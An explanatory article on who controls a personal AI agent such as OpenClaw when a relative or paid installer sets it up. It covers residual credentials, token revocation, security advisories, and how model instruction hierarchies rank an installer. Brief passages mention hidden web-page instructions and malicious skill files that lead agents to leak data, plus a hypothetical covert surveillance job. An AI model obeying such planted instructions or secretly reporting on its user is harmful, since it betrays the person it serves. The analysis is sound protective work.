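# Who controls an AI agent that someone else installed and configured for you

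## How people come to use an agent that someone else set up

A personal AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to act through a person's accounts, files and devices. A chatbot can explain how to rearrange a dentist's appointment, but an agent can read the dentist's email, move the calendar entry and write back to confirm. Somebody has to give the agent access to the email and calendar, and often this is a son, partner, colleague or paid technician rather than the person the agent works for. Whoever set up the agent may still know the passwords, have a way into the machine and be able to rewrite the agent's instructions, and people disagree about who controls the agent in that case.

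Maria, an invented example, is 74 and keeps missing appointments. Her nephew rents a small server, installs an agent on it and connects the agent to her email, calendar, messages and bank alerts. Maria writes to the agent from her phone, much as she would to a friend. She has never seen the server. Her nephew pays for it and has the login.

### The parts of an agent

OpenClaw, a free program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, shows what the nephew has to put together. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator, dates its release to November 2025 and defines it as an open-source platform that acts as a personal assistant through ordinary chat apps. OpenClaw uses an existing AI model and is not one itself, as a reporter explained in Scientific American's *OpenClaw*. The model, which may come from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI or run on the owner's hardware,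 takes in text and produces text. All the other parts feed it text and act on its output.

Suppose Maria uses WhatsApp, her message channel, to ask whether the dentist has replied. Her message goes to the gateway, a program that runs continuously on the rented server and connects the model to everything else. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, a single gateway handles all the messaging services and is the only program on the machine that opens a WhatsApp session. If the nephew has made a list of permitted senders, the gateway checks Maria's number against it. OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* strongly recommends such a list for every channel.

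The gateway then assembles what the model will read. At the start of each session it puts several plain text files in front of Maria's message. These are the instruction files, and OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* describes them one by one:

- AGENTS.md holds the operating instructions: rules, priorities, how to behave.
- SOUL.md sets the persona, the tone and the boundaries.
- USER.md describes the person the agent serves, including her preferences, her relationships and how she likes to communicate.
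- MEMORY.md is the long-term memory, with facts and decisions that carry over from one session to the next. A separate log records each day.

Anyone who can open the settings page can edit these files. When a new agent first runs, it normally takes its user through a routine that helps fill them in. Whoever installs the agent can switch that routine off and supply finished files. Maria's first conversation may therefore be with an agent that already has a description, written by her nephew, of who she is and what she wants.

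After reading all this, the model produces either an answer or a request to use a tool. Tools are functions the agent uses to act, such as reading and writing files, running commands on the server and sending messages. When the reporter for Scientific American asked an OpenClaw agent to transcribe some voice memos, it downloaded and installed transcription software, then saved the transcripts in a document on the desktop. Once someone has paired a phone with the gateway, the phone can also give the agent access to its camera, screen recordings and location.

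OpenClaw describes the section about tools in AGENTS.md as guidance only. A separate policy in the configuration controls which tools the agent has. If the nephew writes "never run commands on the server" in AGENTS.md, the model receives that instruction but still has the tool for running commands.

To access Maria's mailbox, a tool also needs a credential, which is anything that proves identity to a service. This might be her password or a token, a string that lets a program into an account without the password. OpenClaw keeps configuration, credentials and past sessions in a separate folder from the instruction files. Both folders are normally on the machine that runs the gateway, which in Maria's case is the one her nephew rents.

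### The people around it

Maria is the principal, the person the agent is supposed to act for. Her nephew is the installer. If he goes on fixing things after that Sunday, he is also a helper, the relative, friend or carer who keeps assisting someone with technology. A paid installer usually leaves when the job is done, but may still have access afterwards. The AI company supplies the model and sets rules for its use. It probably doesn't know about the nephew, but whatever the agent reads for Maria passes through the company's servers unless the model runs locally.

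Some agents don't need a gateway at home or on a rented server. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) notes, for example, that the vendor hosts the infrastructure for ChatGPT Agent. The nephew doesn't control the server in that case, but he may still be the one who opened the account, knows its password or linked the mailbox to it.

Maria could hardly have set up an early version of OpenClaw herself. Installation took an API key (the credential a program uses to access a company's model) and a series of typed commands. Huxiu's *OpenClaw 2.0发布难阻用户流失，龙虾之父困于浪潮* (2026), a Chinese account of the program's rise and decline, reports that people without a fair knowledge of computers had almost no chance of managing this. Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026) likewise describes non-technical users who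 found the work too slow, too hard and too expensive.

Version 2.0, released on 31 August 2026, removed much of this difficulty. It detects the user's existing ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions and moves much of the remaining set-up into a conversation with the agent. Some users still seem likely to need someone to install and maintain the agent, mainly because of upkeep. Before version 2.0, the project had put out 106 releases in 230 days, roughly one every two days, and InfoQ reports that upgrading to 2.0 left some people with broken gateways and lost automations. When that happens to Maria, she will ring her nephew, and he will need access to the agent. Users of a self-hosted agent are still responsible for more of the security configuration than customers of a vendor-hosted one. Version 2.0 also lets several people join one agent session with its context intact, a feature that InfoQ links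 to families as well as development teams.

### A market for installers

In early 2026, people in China began paying others to install OpenClaw, an AI agent. Sellers on social media charged about 300 yuan (a little over US$40) to install it remotely and 500 yuan to do it in person, according to City News Service's *AI Agent Tool Goes Viral in China, Sparks US$36,000 Installation Boom* (5 March 2026). Some charged as much as 1,000 yuan for a session with tutorials and troubleshooting.

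One customer in Beijing paid 499 yuan for a stranger to visit and connect OpenClaw, an autonomous program, to the customer's work accounts on Feishu, a workplace messaging app, and GitHub, where programmers keep their code. The price included a month's use of a model. The installer had worked in internet operations and had no technical background. He started offering the service after seeing other people's advertisements for it, and was now getting several orders a day.

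Other sellers grew much bigger. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, one Beijing programmer's sideline grew within weeks into a business with more than 100 employees and 7,000 orders. At 300 to 500 yuan each, those orders would bring in 2.1 to 3.5 million yuan. A customer of a firm that size may never learn which employee typed in the passwords. City News Service also repeats a social media user's figure of 260,000 yuan earned in "just days". That figure deserves more caution, because at the usual prices it implies about 520 to 870 installations, so the seller either had staff or exaggerated.

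It is less clear how many customers resembled Maria. The Wire China describes retirees and housewives in long queues at technology companies' pop-up events, but the installer with no technical background said that most of his clients worked in film, media, finance or tech. Both can be true, since a free event and a 499-yuan house call draw different people. Media coverage also partly created the image of the grandmother with a lobster. *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026) cites analysts who think the coverage may have overstated the Chinese public's enthusiasm. All these numbers measure demand, but the most important number for the question of control is how many installers kept a password or a remote connection after the job, and that is missing.

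By mid-March some customers were paying to have the agent removed. Cao and Jiang, in *China's OpenClaw users paid to install viral AI agent*, found "uninstall OpenClaw" trending on Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. A seller in Shanghai charged 299 yuan for a removal, about the price of a remote installation, and had completed more than ten. They describe platforms as "flooded" with such offers, though one seller's ten or so removals are few compared with 7,000 orders. A customer who pays for a removal gives a second stranger access to the machine.

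Weekly downloads from npm, the registry that distributes the program, passed 1.5 million in mid-March but have since fallen back to their level before the craze, according to Huxiu. Capelouto attributes the decline mostly to the difficulty of the software and the cost of running the model. Capelouto also reports that the United States now has more OpenClaw installations than China.

### What the authorities warned about

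Chinese agencies issued a series of warnings that March. On 10 March, the national computer emergency response team called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile" and said that improper installation and use had already created serious risks (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*). An attacker who found a way in could take over the whole system. An attacker could also hide instructions in a web page for the agent to read.

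A day later, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026), the industry ministry's vulnerability database published "six dos and six don'ts". The full text, in Huanqiu's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!* (2026), has a passage on personal assistants that covers Maria's situation. It warns of excessive permissions that let an intruder read, change or delete any file, and of keys stored on the machine in plain text. It advises users to grant the least access the task needs, to require a second confirmation before the agent deletes files or sends data, and never to deploy the program from an administrator account or turn off detailed logs.

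A centre under the Ministry of Public Security said on 13 March that many installations were open to the internet. On 22 March the emergency response centre and an industry association issued joint guidelines advising individuals to run OpenClaw only on a dedicated device or in an isolated environment such as a virtual machine, and to keep sensitive personal data out of it (summarised in Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*).

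This is sound advice against hackers, but it suits Maria poorly. An assistant that may not touch sensitive personal data cannot read her email or her bank alerts. Setting up a virtual machine with minimal permissions also takes more skill than the installation the guidelines were meant to make safe, so a person who wants to follow them needs an expert even more. The ministry's six dos and six don'ts deal with outside threats and contain no advice on choosing an installer or removing the installer's access afterwards.

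Shanghai Jian Qiao University's safety notice, *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, lists paid installation by third parties among the core risks. It warns that an untrustworthy installer could steal API keys or plant hidden programs, so that the system has a back door from the start, but it cites no case in which this happened. It also advises against model services from unknown resellers, because whoever provides the model receives everything the agent reads, including passwords. The choice of installer matters here too, because the person doing the set-up usually picks the provider. The Beijing customer whose 499 yuan included a month's model use had in effect let the installer choose.

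Changes to the technical defaults have made the installer matter more. According to the same notice, old versions of the gateway accepted connections from any network address. In the later OpenClaw documentation, the default address is one that only the machine itself can reach, and the documentation recommends a private network or an encrypted tunnel for remote access. If a gateway running a version like that is open to the internet, it is usually because somebody decided to open it during set-up.

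### Whose agent is it?

There are three main answers to who controls Maria's agent. A system administrator would probably say that whoever has access to the server controls it. Here that is the nephew, who can log in, read the stored credentials and switch the agent off. OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, with its rule of one trust boundary per gateway, fits this view. A second answer is that whoever wrote the instructions controls the agent, because those files shape what it does on days when nobody logs in. The third is that Maria is in charge, whatever the others can technically do, because the accounts are hers and the agent acts in her name.

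Some people see the nephew as a carer whose continued access keeps the agent working for a woman who cannot repair it. Others would treat any installer as a possible adversary, because a jealous husband or a dishonest technician could use the same access for surveillance and theft. It is hard to tell these people apart in the software, since a kind nephew and a jealous husband log in with the same password and edit the same files. A design that shuts the installer out on the first evening would protect a wife whose husband set up her agent so that he could read her messages, but it would also leave Maria with a broken gateway the first time an update goes wrong. Which mistake is worse depends partly on how common each kind of installer is, and partly on whether a nephew can do the repairs without being able to read the mail.

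## The view that control belongs to whoever holds the keys

A system administrator might try to work out who controls Maria's agent by asking whether she or her nephew would get their way if they wanted opposite things.

Suppose Maria tells the agent to keep her conversations private, even from the family. Even if the model follows that instruction perfectly, her nephew can log in to the server he rents and open the database where OpenClaw keeps the conversations. He can also stop the program, connect it to another model, rewrite the file that describes Maria, or replace the whole installation with last week's copy. Maria has no comparable power over the server, and any safeguard she asks the agent for is stored there, in a file he can change.

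Security engineers look at credential custody, meaning who holds, can read or can reissue the credentials that the agent uses. Reissuing is easy to overlook, but someone who has thrown away every password and can still order new ones has given up very little control. The nephew may be scrupulous and never look, but security engineers leave his intentions out because Maria can't check them, they may change after a family row, and a thief who takes his laptop gets the saved login regardless.

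### OpenClaw's trust model

OpenClaw's maintainers have written this view into their security policy. OpenClaw supports one trust boundary per gateway, and the software doesn't try to protect people inside that boundary from one another. They may be a single operator or a team whose members all trust each other. (In OpenClaw's documents, an operator is anyone with administrative access. AI companies use the word for whoever deploys their model.) Anyone who can modify the gateway's files or configuration counts as a trusted operator. "Trusted" is slightly misleading, since it means that the software will follow this person's instructions, and nobody has vetted them.

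The project also uses this policy to decide which complaints count as security bugs. It treats an operator listing conversations or reading chat history as normal use, so the maintainers close reports that call this a flaw. If Maria found out that her nephew had read her chats and she reported it as a vulnerability, she could expect them to close her report too.

According to OpenClaw's *Operator scopes*, a connection can have a read permission, which covers logs and conversations, a write permission, which covers sending messages and using tools, or a permission for managing devices. An administrative permission includes all of these and also allows changes to the configuration. An administrator can also assign named roles that limit what each person sees. These roles are part of the configuration, so anyone who can edit it on the server can widen his own role, including a nephew who was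 given a narrow one for repairs. OpenClaw's *Identity and roles* presents roles as a way to organise people who already trust each other.

For people who don't, the advice is to run separate gateways, ideally on separate machines. That would keep Maria's agent apart from her neighbour's, but not from her nephew if he ran both gateways.

OpenClaw's May 2026 security guidance recommends one user per machine, with one gateway for that user. This assumes the user and the operator are the same person, as they are when a programmer installs his own assistant. In Maria's case, however, the gateway treats her nephew as the operator and her as a phone number on a list of permitted senders.

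### What each key opens

Residual access is the access an installer still has after finishing the work, and it usually takes more than one form. After one Sunday's work, the nephew may have half a dozen ways in and have forgotten some of them.

The nephew gets the most control from the server login and the hosting company account, which can usually reset that login. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* lists what is on the disk: the WhatsApp credentials, tokens for connected services, the login for the AI model, often the gateway token, and the conversations, including anything private Maria typed. OpenClaw recommends encrypting the disk and restricting the files to one user account on the machine. Both are sensible precautions against thieves and other users of the machine, but they don't stop the nephew, who can unlock the disk and log in to that account. Moving credentials into a separate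 store also does little to limit his access, and OpenClaw warns that the agent's file tools can still read any plaintext copies left on the disk.

If the agent ran on Maria's laptop, the same files would be there, and the laptop's password would be the key that mattered. Other agents work similarly. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, keeps login credentials on disk and doesn't encrypt its stored transcripts.

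The gateway token is a shared secret that lets a program connect to the gateway. Someone who has lost the server login but kept a copy of the token can still connect if he can reach the gateway. OpenClaw treats anyone with the token as a trusted operator, and over some kinds of connection it gives him the full default permissions even if he asked for fewer. Alibaba Cloud's *Your OpenClaw might be compromised! Secure it now* warns that a person with the token could run commands on the server and operate the agent's browser. When researchers found a way to steal tokens from early versions, the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* described the result as "full gateway compromise".

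OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol auth* explains that pairing registers a device with the gateway and gives the device its own token, separate from the shared one. The nephew may have paired his laptop to control the gateway from home. He may also have paired Maria's phone or computer so that the agent can use it, in which case the gateway's operator can send it commands too. On a paired Mac, according to OpenClaw, this can amount to running programs remotely. The more intrusive commands need an extra entry in the configuration, which the nephew can edit.

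Removing a device is harder for Maria than for her nephew. OpenClaw's *Devices* states that a device without administrative permission can remove no entry but its own. If Maria installs the phone app and pairs it with the ordinary set-up code, the phone's token includes neither administrative permission nor the power to manage pairings. She can't use that phone to remove her nephew's laptop, but his laptop has administrative permission, so he can use it to remove her phone.

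Maria's agent talks to her over WhatsApp, and the credentials for that session are on the server. If her nephew had chosen Telegram, the bot would belong to the Telegram account that created it. According to BotHelp, a chatbot service, a bot's owner has access to its messages and other data and can delete the bot. The owner can also cancel the bot's token and get a new one in the same step. Chat2Desk's *Token change for Telegram API* tells customers who have lost access that only the owner can generate a token. Her nephew could transfer ownership to Maria, but he would have to start the transfer from his account, which BotHelp says must have had two-step verification switched on for at least a week. BotHelp also advises replacing the token after outside specialists have worked on an account. This is good advice for customers of a paid OpenClaw installer, but they can't follow it if the installer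 owns the bot.

The key to the AI model gives less access, and it doesn't open Maria's mailbox. The danger Alibaba Cloud describes is mainly financial, because anyone with the key can run up charges on the account behind it. But the owner of that account can cancel it, which stops the agent from answering. If Maria's nephew pays for the account, he could cancel it while clearing out old subscriptions because he has forgotten what it was for. If the agent runs on Maria's own ChatGPT or Claude subscription, his server holds a login to an account she pays for.

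Tokens for connected apps probably matter most to her privacy. Whoever has one can do whatever she, or her nephew on her behalf, agreed to when connecting the account. An email token might allow only reading, or also sending and deleting. Either way, it gives access to any bank alerts and password-reset messages in her email.

A recovery email address or phone number normally shows its holder nothing, but when somebody forgets a password, the service sends a code there, and whoever receives it can choose a new password. Telegram warns people who skip the recovery email that a forgotten password will lock them out for good, according to Gadget Hacks' *How to Change the Owner of a Telegram Group Chat*. A nephew who enters his own number to help a forgetful aunt has a kind reason to do so, but he can then replace her password without ever having known it.

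A full OpenClaw backup contains the configuration, the credentials and the conversations. OpenClaw recommends keeping the instruction files and the memory in a private online repository, and whoever owns that repository has a copy of what the agent has remembered about Maria. Scheduled backups to an online repository leave out credentials by default, but conversation transcripts aren't on the list of what they omit. Maria can make a backed-up credential useless by cancelling it, but she has no way to do that to a conversation.

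### Maria's keys

The table covers a case in which Maria's email and calendar are with Google and her nephew opened the accounts for the server and the AI model in his own name. "Password change" means a new password for her Google account, since she would probably think of that one. "Deletion" means that someone runs OpenClaw's uninstaller on the server and accepts the suggested options. If Maria deletes an app from her phone, nothing on the server changes.

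According to OpenClaw's *Uninstall*, the uninstaller preselects only the gateway service. Credentials, conversations and instruction files remain unless the person running it selects them too.

| Item | Who holds it after set-up | Survives a password change? | Survives deletion of the app? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server login and hosting account | Nephew | Yes | Yes |
| Gateway token | Nephew, with a copy on the server | Yes, until someone replaces the token itself | The copy stays, but opens nothing while the gateway is off |
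| Nephew's paired laptop | Nephew | Yes, and probably a new gateway token as well | The pairing record stays, but is no use while the gateway is off |
| WhatsApp session | On the server, within the nephew's reach | Yes, it has its own credentials | The credentials stay on the disk |
| AI model key | Nephew, who pays the bill | Yes | Yes, until he cancels it |
| Token that includes Gmail | On the server, within the nephew's reach | No, Google cancels it | Yes, until Maria withdraws access at Google |
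| Token for the calendar alone | On the server, within the nephew's reach | Yes | Yes, until Maria withdraws access at Google |
| Recovery number for her Google account | Nephew, if he entered his own | Yes | Yes |
| Backups | Nephew, wherever he put them | Yes, though a copied Gmail token no longer works | Yes |

Selecting everything in the uninstaller would delete the gateway token, the pairing record, the WhatsApp credentials and the server's copies of the Google tokens. But Google would still accept those tokens from anyone who had another copy, for instance in a backup. According to Remote OpenClaw, a blog about the program, uninstalling doesn't cancel Slack or Discord tokens either. After a customer pays a stranger 299 yuan to remove OpenClaw, several services may therefore still accept the agent's tokens.

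### Why a token can outlive a password

The email and calendar rows differ because of how programs connect to accounts. When the nephew links Maria's calendar, Google asks for her password on its own page and then lists the permissions. Once someone agrees, Google gives the agent a token for those permissions, which the agent uses from then on instead of the password. This is mostly a good arrangement, since the agent doesn't learn the password and Maria can withdraw one program's access without affecting the others. But changing the password doesn't end the agent's access to the calendar, because Google checks the password only when someone signs in, and the agent no longer needs to.

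A company can decide to cancel tokens whenever the password changes. Google announced a plan to do so in late 2015, then dropped it for its business customers. The replacement, described in Google's *Increased account security via OAuth 2.0 token revocation* (2016), applied only to tokens with access to mail, to spare administrators confusion and users disruption. Google still cancels mail tokens, and its *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* explains that mail programs stop syncing until the user signs in again. Nylas' *Why do Google accounts with `calendar` scopes aren't turning invalid* confirms that a calendar-only token stays valid.

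So the effect of Maria's new password depends on how her nephew linked her email and calendar, which she probably never saw. If he linked them in one step, with one token for both, the new password should cancel access to both, because the rule covers any token that includes Gmail. If he linked them separately, the agent loses access to her email but keeps reading her calendar. Maria would notice that the agent's email access had stopped, and could reasonably conclude that she had shut everyone out.

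Some tokens expire even if nobody revokes them. Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026) lists six months without use as one reason, which doesn't affect an agent that checks the calendar every morning. It also lists a seven-day limit for outside apps still in Google's testing mode, so a connection that the nephew built and never took out of testing may fail within a week.

If a gateway checks the token only when a connection starts, cancelling the token later doesn't end the session. OpenClaw had several faults of this kind in spring 2026. Removing a device left its live session running until version 2026.3.28, according to GCVE's *GHSA-2PR2-HCV6-7GWV* (2026). Live sessions also survived a change of the gateway token until version 2026.4.8, according to OSV's *GHSA-5h3f-885m-v22w* (2026). A worse fault let the old token keep working after it was replaced, on gateways that fetched it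 through a reference to a secret stored elsewhere. OSV's *CVE-2026-43585* (2026) rates its severity at 9.2 out of 10 and dates the fix to version 2026.4.15. The maintainers have fixed all three faults, but Maria gets the fixes only when someone updates the server, which is her nephew's job.

### Who can undo a cancellation

Cancelling a key delays Maria's nephew by only a few minutes, because he owns whatever issues the keys. If a friend helps Maria replace the gateway token, the new token normally goes into the configuration on the server, where her nephew can read it. If the friend also removes the nephew's laptop from the list of paired devices, the nephew can log in to the server and approve it again. Maria and the friend can't cancel a Telegram bot's token without the nephew's account, and if he cancelled it for them, the new token would appear on his screen.

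This can happen by accident. OpenClaw warns that restoring a backup rolls back approvals along with everything else. A nephew who restores last month's copy after a bad upgrade may bring back access that Maria has since removed.

If Maria controls her Google account, she can withdraw the agent's access to her mailbox, and her nephew can't then create a new token from the server, because Google requires someone to sign in as Maria. He would need her password or a way to reset it, so the account's recovery number deserves nearly as much attention as the server login, although the number itself doesn't let him see anything.

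The security engineer's view that one person has ultimate control doesn't quite fit Maria's case. Her nephew owns the hosting account, which everything on the server depends on, so he can switch the agent off or read what it has stored. But the agent gets new mail and appointments through Maria's Google account, and she can cut off that access. Her nephew is in the stronger position, mainly because he knows what access he has, while she may not know that the agent has access she can cancel. If he also has her Google password or the recovery number, he can control both accounts, and the engineer's view fits.

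### Overruling the agent and running it

With a hosted service, a company holds some of these keys. With ChatGPT Agent, the nephew may still have the account password, the recovery details and the payment card, but OpenAI has the rest, and its rules bind him as well as Maria. Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* compared the two products and found that ChatGPT Agent typically asks for confirmation before consequential actions, such as sending an email, and blocks bank transfers altogether. OpenClaw has no such checks. The block on transfers should apply no matter who is logged in. The confirmation step is weaker protection because a nephew logged in as Maria can confirm his own request.

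A well-known company may not hold the keys to software that carries its name. Anthropic offers a version of its Claude Desktop app that runs on third-party services, and Anthropic's *User identity and local data* describes it as having no Anthropic account, no sign-in step and no cloud history. Conversations, settings and credentials are all stored on the device. On this view, control of that product depends on who can unlock the computer.

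The view also has trouble with companies that can override the nephew. The hosting company can shut down his server and could probably read an unencrypted disk. The AI company can cut off the model. If control belongs to whoever could override everyone else, then the hosting company controls Maria's agent, even though it has never heard of her. A security engineer would reply that the hosting company has no interest in a 74-year-old's dental appointments, whereas a relative might have one. That is a fair reply, but it makes control depend partly on who is likely to use a key, and therefore on motives and family relationships, which the original argument had set aside.

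People can also direct the agent without the server login. According to OpenClaw, everyone who can message an agent with tools shares its authority to use them, and most failures happen when someone asks the bot for something and the bot does it. Maria can therefore have the agent use any tool her nephew gave it, on a machine she has never seen, and so can anyone who picks up her unlocked phone.

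The more basic difficulty is that someone can be able to step in without deciding what happens. Suppose the agent reads Maria's email, moves her dentist appointment to Thursday and tells her daughter about the change. Her nephew, who holds the keys, could have prevented all of this, but he hasn't logged in for months and didn't ask for any of it that day. His access still seems to have effects when he doesn't use it, because Maria may decide not to ask the agent about changing her will if she knows he can read her conversations. Knowing who holds the keys is therefore a good way to tell who could pry, block the agent or take it over. But it does little to explain why the agent chose Thursday, or why it wrote to the daughter without checking first. To explain those choices, one has to look at what the model was given at the time, which was Maria's message and the files her nephew wrote when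 he set up the agent.

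## The view that control belongs to whoever wrote the instructions

Suppose Maria's nephew moves abroad and hands the server, the hosting account and every password over to her neighbour. The neighbour changes all the logins but leaves the rest alone to avoid breaking anything. By the security engineer's test, control has passed to the neighbour. But the nephew's decisions still shape what the agent does for Maria, even though he can no longer log in. It addresses her in the tone he picked, ignores the newsletters he listed and copies him in on letters from the hospital.

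In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) examined how much depends on an agent's set-up. They read the code, prompts and default settings of twelve open-source projects: four AI companions, four assistants, one system presented as both, and three reusable components. The companions and assistants shared much of their machinery, such as long-term memory, a timer that wakes the model and a way to message the user first, but their configurations differed. Assistants used these parts to keep tasks going, while companions more often used them to write about the agent's own day or to contact someone just because of the relationship. Users can't discover these differences by chatting, since two agents can sound alike and have very different settings.

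OpenClaw's AGENTS.md file only guides the model, while its tool policy binds it. Feng and colleagues found the same split in both companions and assistants. If Maria tells her agent never to message her before nine, it politely replies "of course" whether a program will block early messages or the model has only saved a note that it might not follow. The researchers didn't run the twelve systems, so they can't tell how often the notes fail.

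### What the nephew decided on Sunday

The nephew made some decisions in seconds and others by leaving a setting alone. The OpenClaw defaults below come from its documentation as of September 2026, shortly after version 2.0.

The instruction files are the obvious place to steer the agent, and even a line that doesn't look like an order can steer it. For example, "Maria gets muddled about dates" is useful background, but if Maria says her appointment is on Thursday and the calendar shows Tuesday, the line gives the model a reason to believe the calendar.

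Memory works similarly, except that it has more authors. The nephew can fill it with facts on the first day, and the agent adds its own notes afterwards. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports that an OpenClaw agent can edit all of these files, including its own operating instructions. This gives Maria more power than she probably realises. She can write "stop copying my nephew in on hospital letters", and the agent can change the rule, unless her nephew has made the file read-only.

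The nephew also chose who may message the agent. If he added himself to the list of permitted senders, he can text "what has she got on this week?" and get an answer from her calendar without logging in to the server.

The nephew may not have to be on Maria's list. By default, OpenClaw lets any agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox (a closed-off environment) access the conversations of every other agent on the same gateway. It can list, read and search them, and send messages into them. If the nephew runs his own assistant on the server he rents for Maria, he can ask it whether his aunt has mentioned her hip. He could narrow this access with one setting. Putting Maria's agent in a sandbox wouldn't protect her, because that limits what her agent can read, and his could still read her conversations. OpenClaw's built-in audit normally lists this arrangement as information, and raises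 it to a warning only if there are signs that the users don't trust each other.

An even broader default lets the agent run commands on the gateway's machine and on paired devices without asking anyone for approval. OpenClaw calls this intentional, and it saves a programmer who installed his own assistant a lot of clicking. For Maria, it means the agent can delete a folder or install a program without asking her first. Another default lets the gateway add a computer for the agent's use without a prompt if the computer's key is already in the operator's account on a machine he controls. ("Operator" is OpenClaw's term, and here it means the nephew.) This check keeps strangers out but doesn't involve Maria.

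Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. They define five levels by the user's role, which ranges from operator, who directs all the work, through collaborator, consultant and approver, to observer. They show that an agent can work at any of these levels with the same model, tools and request. Maria's nephew picked her agent's level. As long as he leaves the approval prompts off, she is at most an observer of the commands.

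Turning the prompts on wouldn't help Maria much if they showed lines of code. According to OpenClaw, its approvals also don't cover everything a script might load once it starts, so even an expert may approve more than he can see. The nephew could have the prompts sent to his phone, which makes sense because he understands them. But whoever approves the agent's work gets a running account of it, so a request to open "solicitor_draft_will.pdf" would show him what Maria is doing.

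Scheduled tasks run without a message from anyone. By default, the gateway wakes the agent every thirty minutes and has it work through the checklist in HEARTBEAT.md. If nothing needs attention, the gateway suppresses the reply, so Maria sees nothing. The nephew can also schedule a job for a particular time, run it in a session separate from Maria's chat and send the result to a channel of his choice. Feng, McDonald and Zhang define the user as whoever makes the initial request. By that definition, the nephew is the user of any job he scheduled, even though the agent is reading Maria's mail.

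Add-ons bring in instructions from people whom neither the user nor the installer has met. Many are "skills", text files that the agent loads as instructions for a kind of task. Shapira and colleagues cite Schmotz and colleagues (2025), who found that hiding malicious instructions in such files was trivially simple and could lead an agent to leak data. A nephew who adds a skill for ordering prescriptions may read only its description.

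### A helpful setting and a quiet one

Suppose the nephew puts this in AGENTS.md: "Ask Maria before you move a medical appointment. Give her the old time and the new one, and wait for her answer." On Wednesday the dentist's office emails to offer Thursday at ten. The agent finds the email at its next half-hourly check and asks Maria on WhatsApp. She says no because she has choir on Thursdays, so the agent writes back to ask for another day. Maria made this decision, even though the nephew wrote the rule. He could make the rule firmer by giving the agent read-only access to the calendar, so that a model that failed to follow it still couldn't change the entry.

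Suppose Maria's nephew also schedules a job for every Sunday at 7 p.m. The agent goes through the week's emails, bank alerts and conversations, writes a page on Maria's health, money and visitors, and sends it to his phone. The job runs in a separate session, so nothing appears in her chat. He might have added it after someone tried to swindle her, and for months the summary may mention only prescriptions and a gas bill. Then in March Maria asks a solicitor about leaving her flat to a friend from the choir. Her nephew learns this from the summary by Sunday night, without logging in, opening a file or asking a question.

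The usual remedies don't stop the job. If Maria changes her Google password, Google cancels the agent's access to her mail, but the report can still draw on her conversations and on a calendar he linked separately. If the neighbour takes over the server and removes the nephew's laptop, the job keeps sending pages abroad until someone reads the list of scheduled tasks and recognises the number. The best argument for looking at instructions as well as credentials is that people can cancel every credential an installer holds and still leave his instructions running.

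In a decent version of the same job, Maria asks for the job to be done, the page covers only missed appointments, and she gets a copy. The two versions might differ by a couple of lines in the configuration.

### Where an installer ranks

AI companies train their models to give some people's instructions more weight than others'. OpenAI (2025) ranks instructions in the Model Spec, its public account of how its models should behave. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Below them are system messages, which only OpenAI can write, then developer instructions, then the user's, and finally guidelines, which context can override. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority of their own. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, which describe changes to the Model Spec up to 18 August 2026, mention no change to this order.

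OpenAI defines a developer as a customer of its API, the service through which programs use its models. A nephew who pays for the API key fits that definition. How much authority his instructions have also depends on how the software passes them to the model.

| How the nephew's text reaches the model | Its rank under OpenAI's rules | If Maria asks for the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| As a developer message | Above Maria's messages | His instruction stands, unless it breaks a higher rule |
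| As a user message sent before hers | Equal to Maria's messages | Her message replaces his, because it is later |
| As a file that the agent opens with a tool | None of its own, though the model may follow it if her request implies that | Her message prevails |

Files that the gateway places ahead of the conversation probably have a developer's rank, so the nephew's instructions outrank his aunt's. He has some advantage even in the third case. OpenAI expects a coding assistant to follow an AGENTS file in a project it is working on, and treats such a file as more trustworthy than a stray document in the downloads folder. It also tells the model to consider how much the user is likely to know about the file and control it. Programmers usually know a lot about the file and have a lot of control over it, but Maria has never heard of AGENTS.md.

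OpenAI gives developers this freedom partly because it trusts that those who restrict their users too much will lose out to competitors. That argument is reasonable for companies selling chatbots, but it doesn't work for the nephew, who has no competitors and isn't trying to attract customers.

Anthropic likewise distinguishes between itself, the operators who build on its API, and the end users. Maria's nephew, who wrote the agent's standing instructions, is the operator in this sense too. Under *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Claude should treat an operator roughly like an employer whom it trusts, though not unconditionally.

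### What he isn't allowed to order

The constitution lets operators limit or adjust what Claude does for users, but not turn Claude against them. Whatever the operator has written, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere, and point them to emergency help when a life is at risk. It shouldn't deceive them into thinking they are talking to a human or manipulate them against their interests. It should refuse to take part in illegal action against them, including unauthorised data collection. If Claude recognised the Sunday report as secret surveillance of its own user, it should refuse to write it.

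OpenAI's Model Spec instead has a relatively small set of rules that neither users nor developers can override, and a larger set of defaults that they can. Honesty towards the user is one of the defaults. In one example, a developer names the bot Fred and tells it to deflect questions about which model it runs on, and the approved answer is that Fred isn't sure. OpenAI notes that misleading people in this way may still break its usage policies, but enforcing those is the company's job, not the model's.

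Several root rules would help Maria more. One forbids the model from sharing private data, or opening new access to it, without explicit authorisation. Another requires the agent to work within a scope that it and the user both understand, and to stop at a set time limit until someone confirms a new scope. A report that runs every Sunday for years without Maria ever agreeing to it would seem to break both. But OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.

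An installer's control also depends on the product. A nephew who runs Maria's agent on his own server with an API key can switch off the honesty default. He shouldn't be able to do that by filling in her preferences in ChatGPT, because OpenAI commits that personalisation there will never override anything above the lowest level of its rules.

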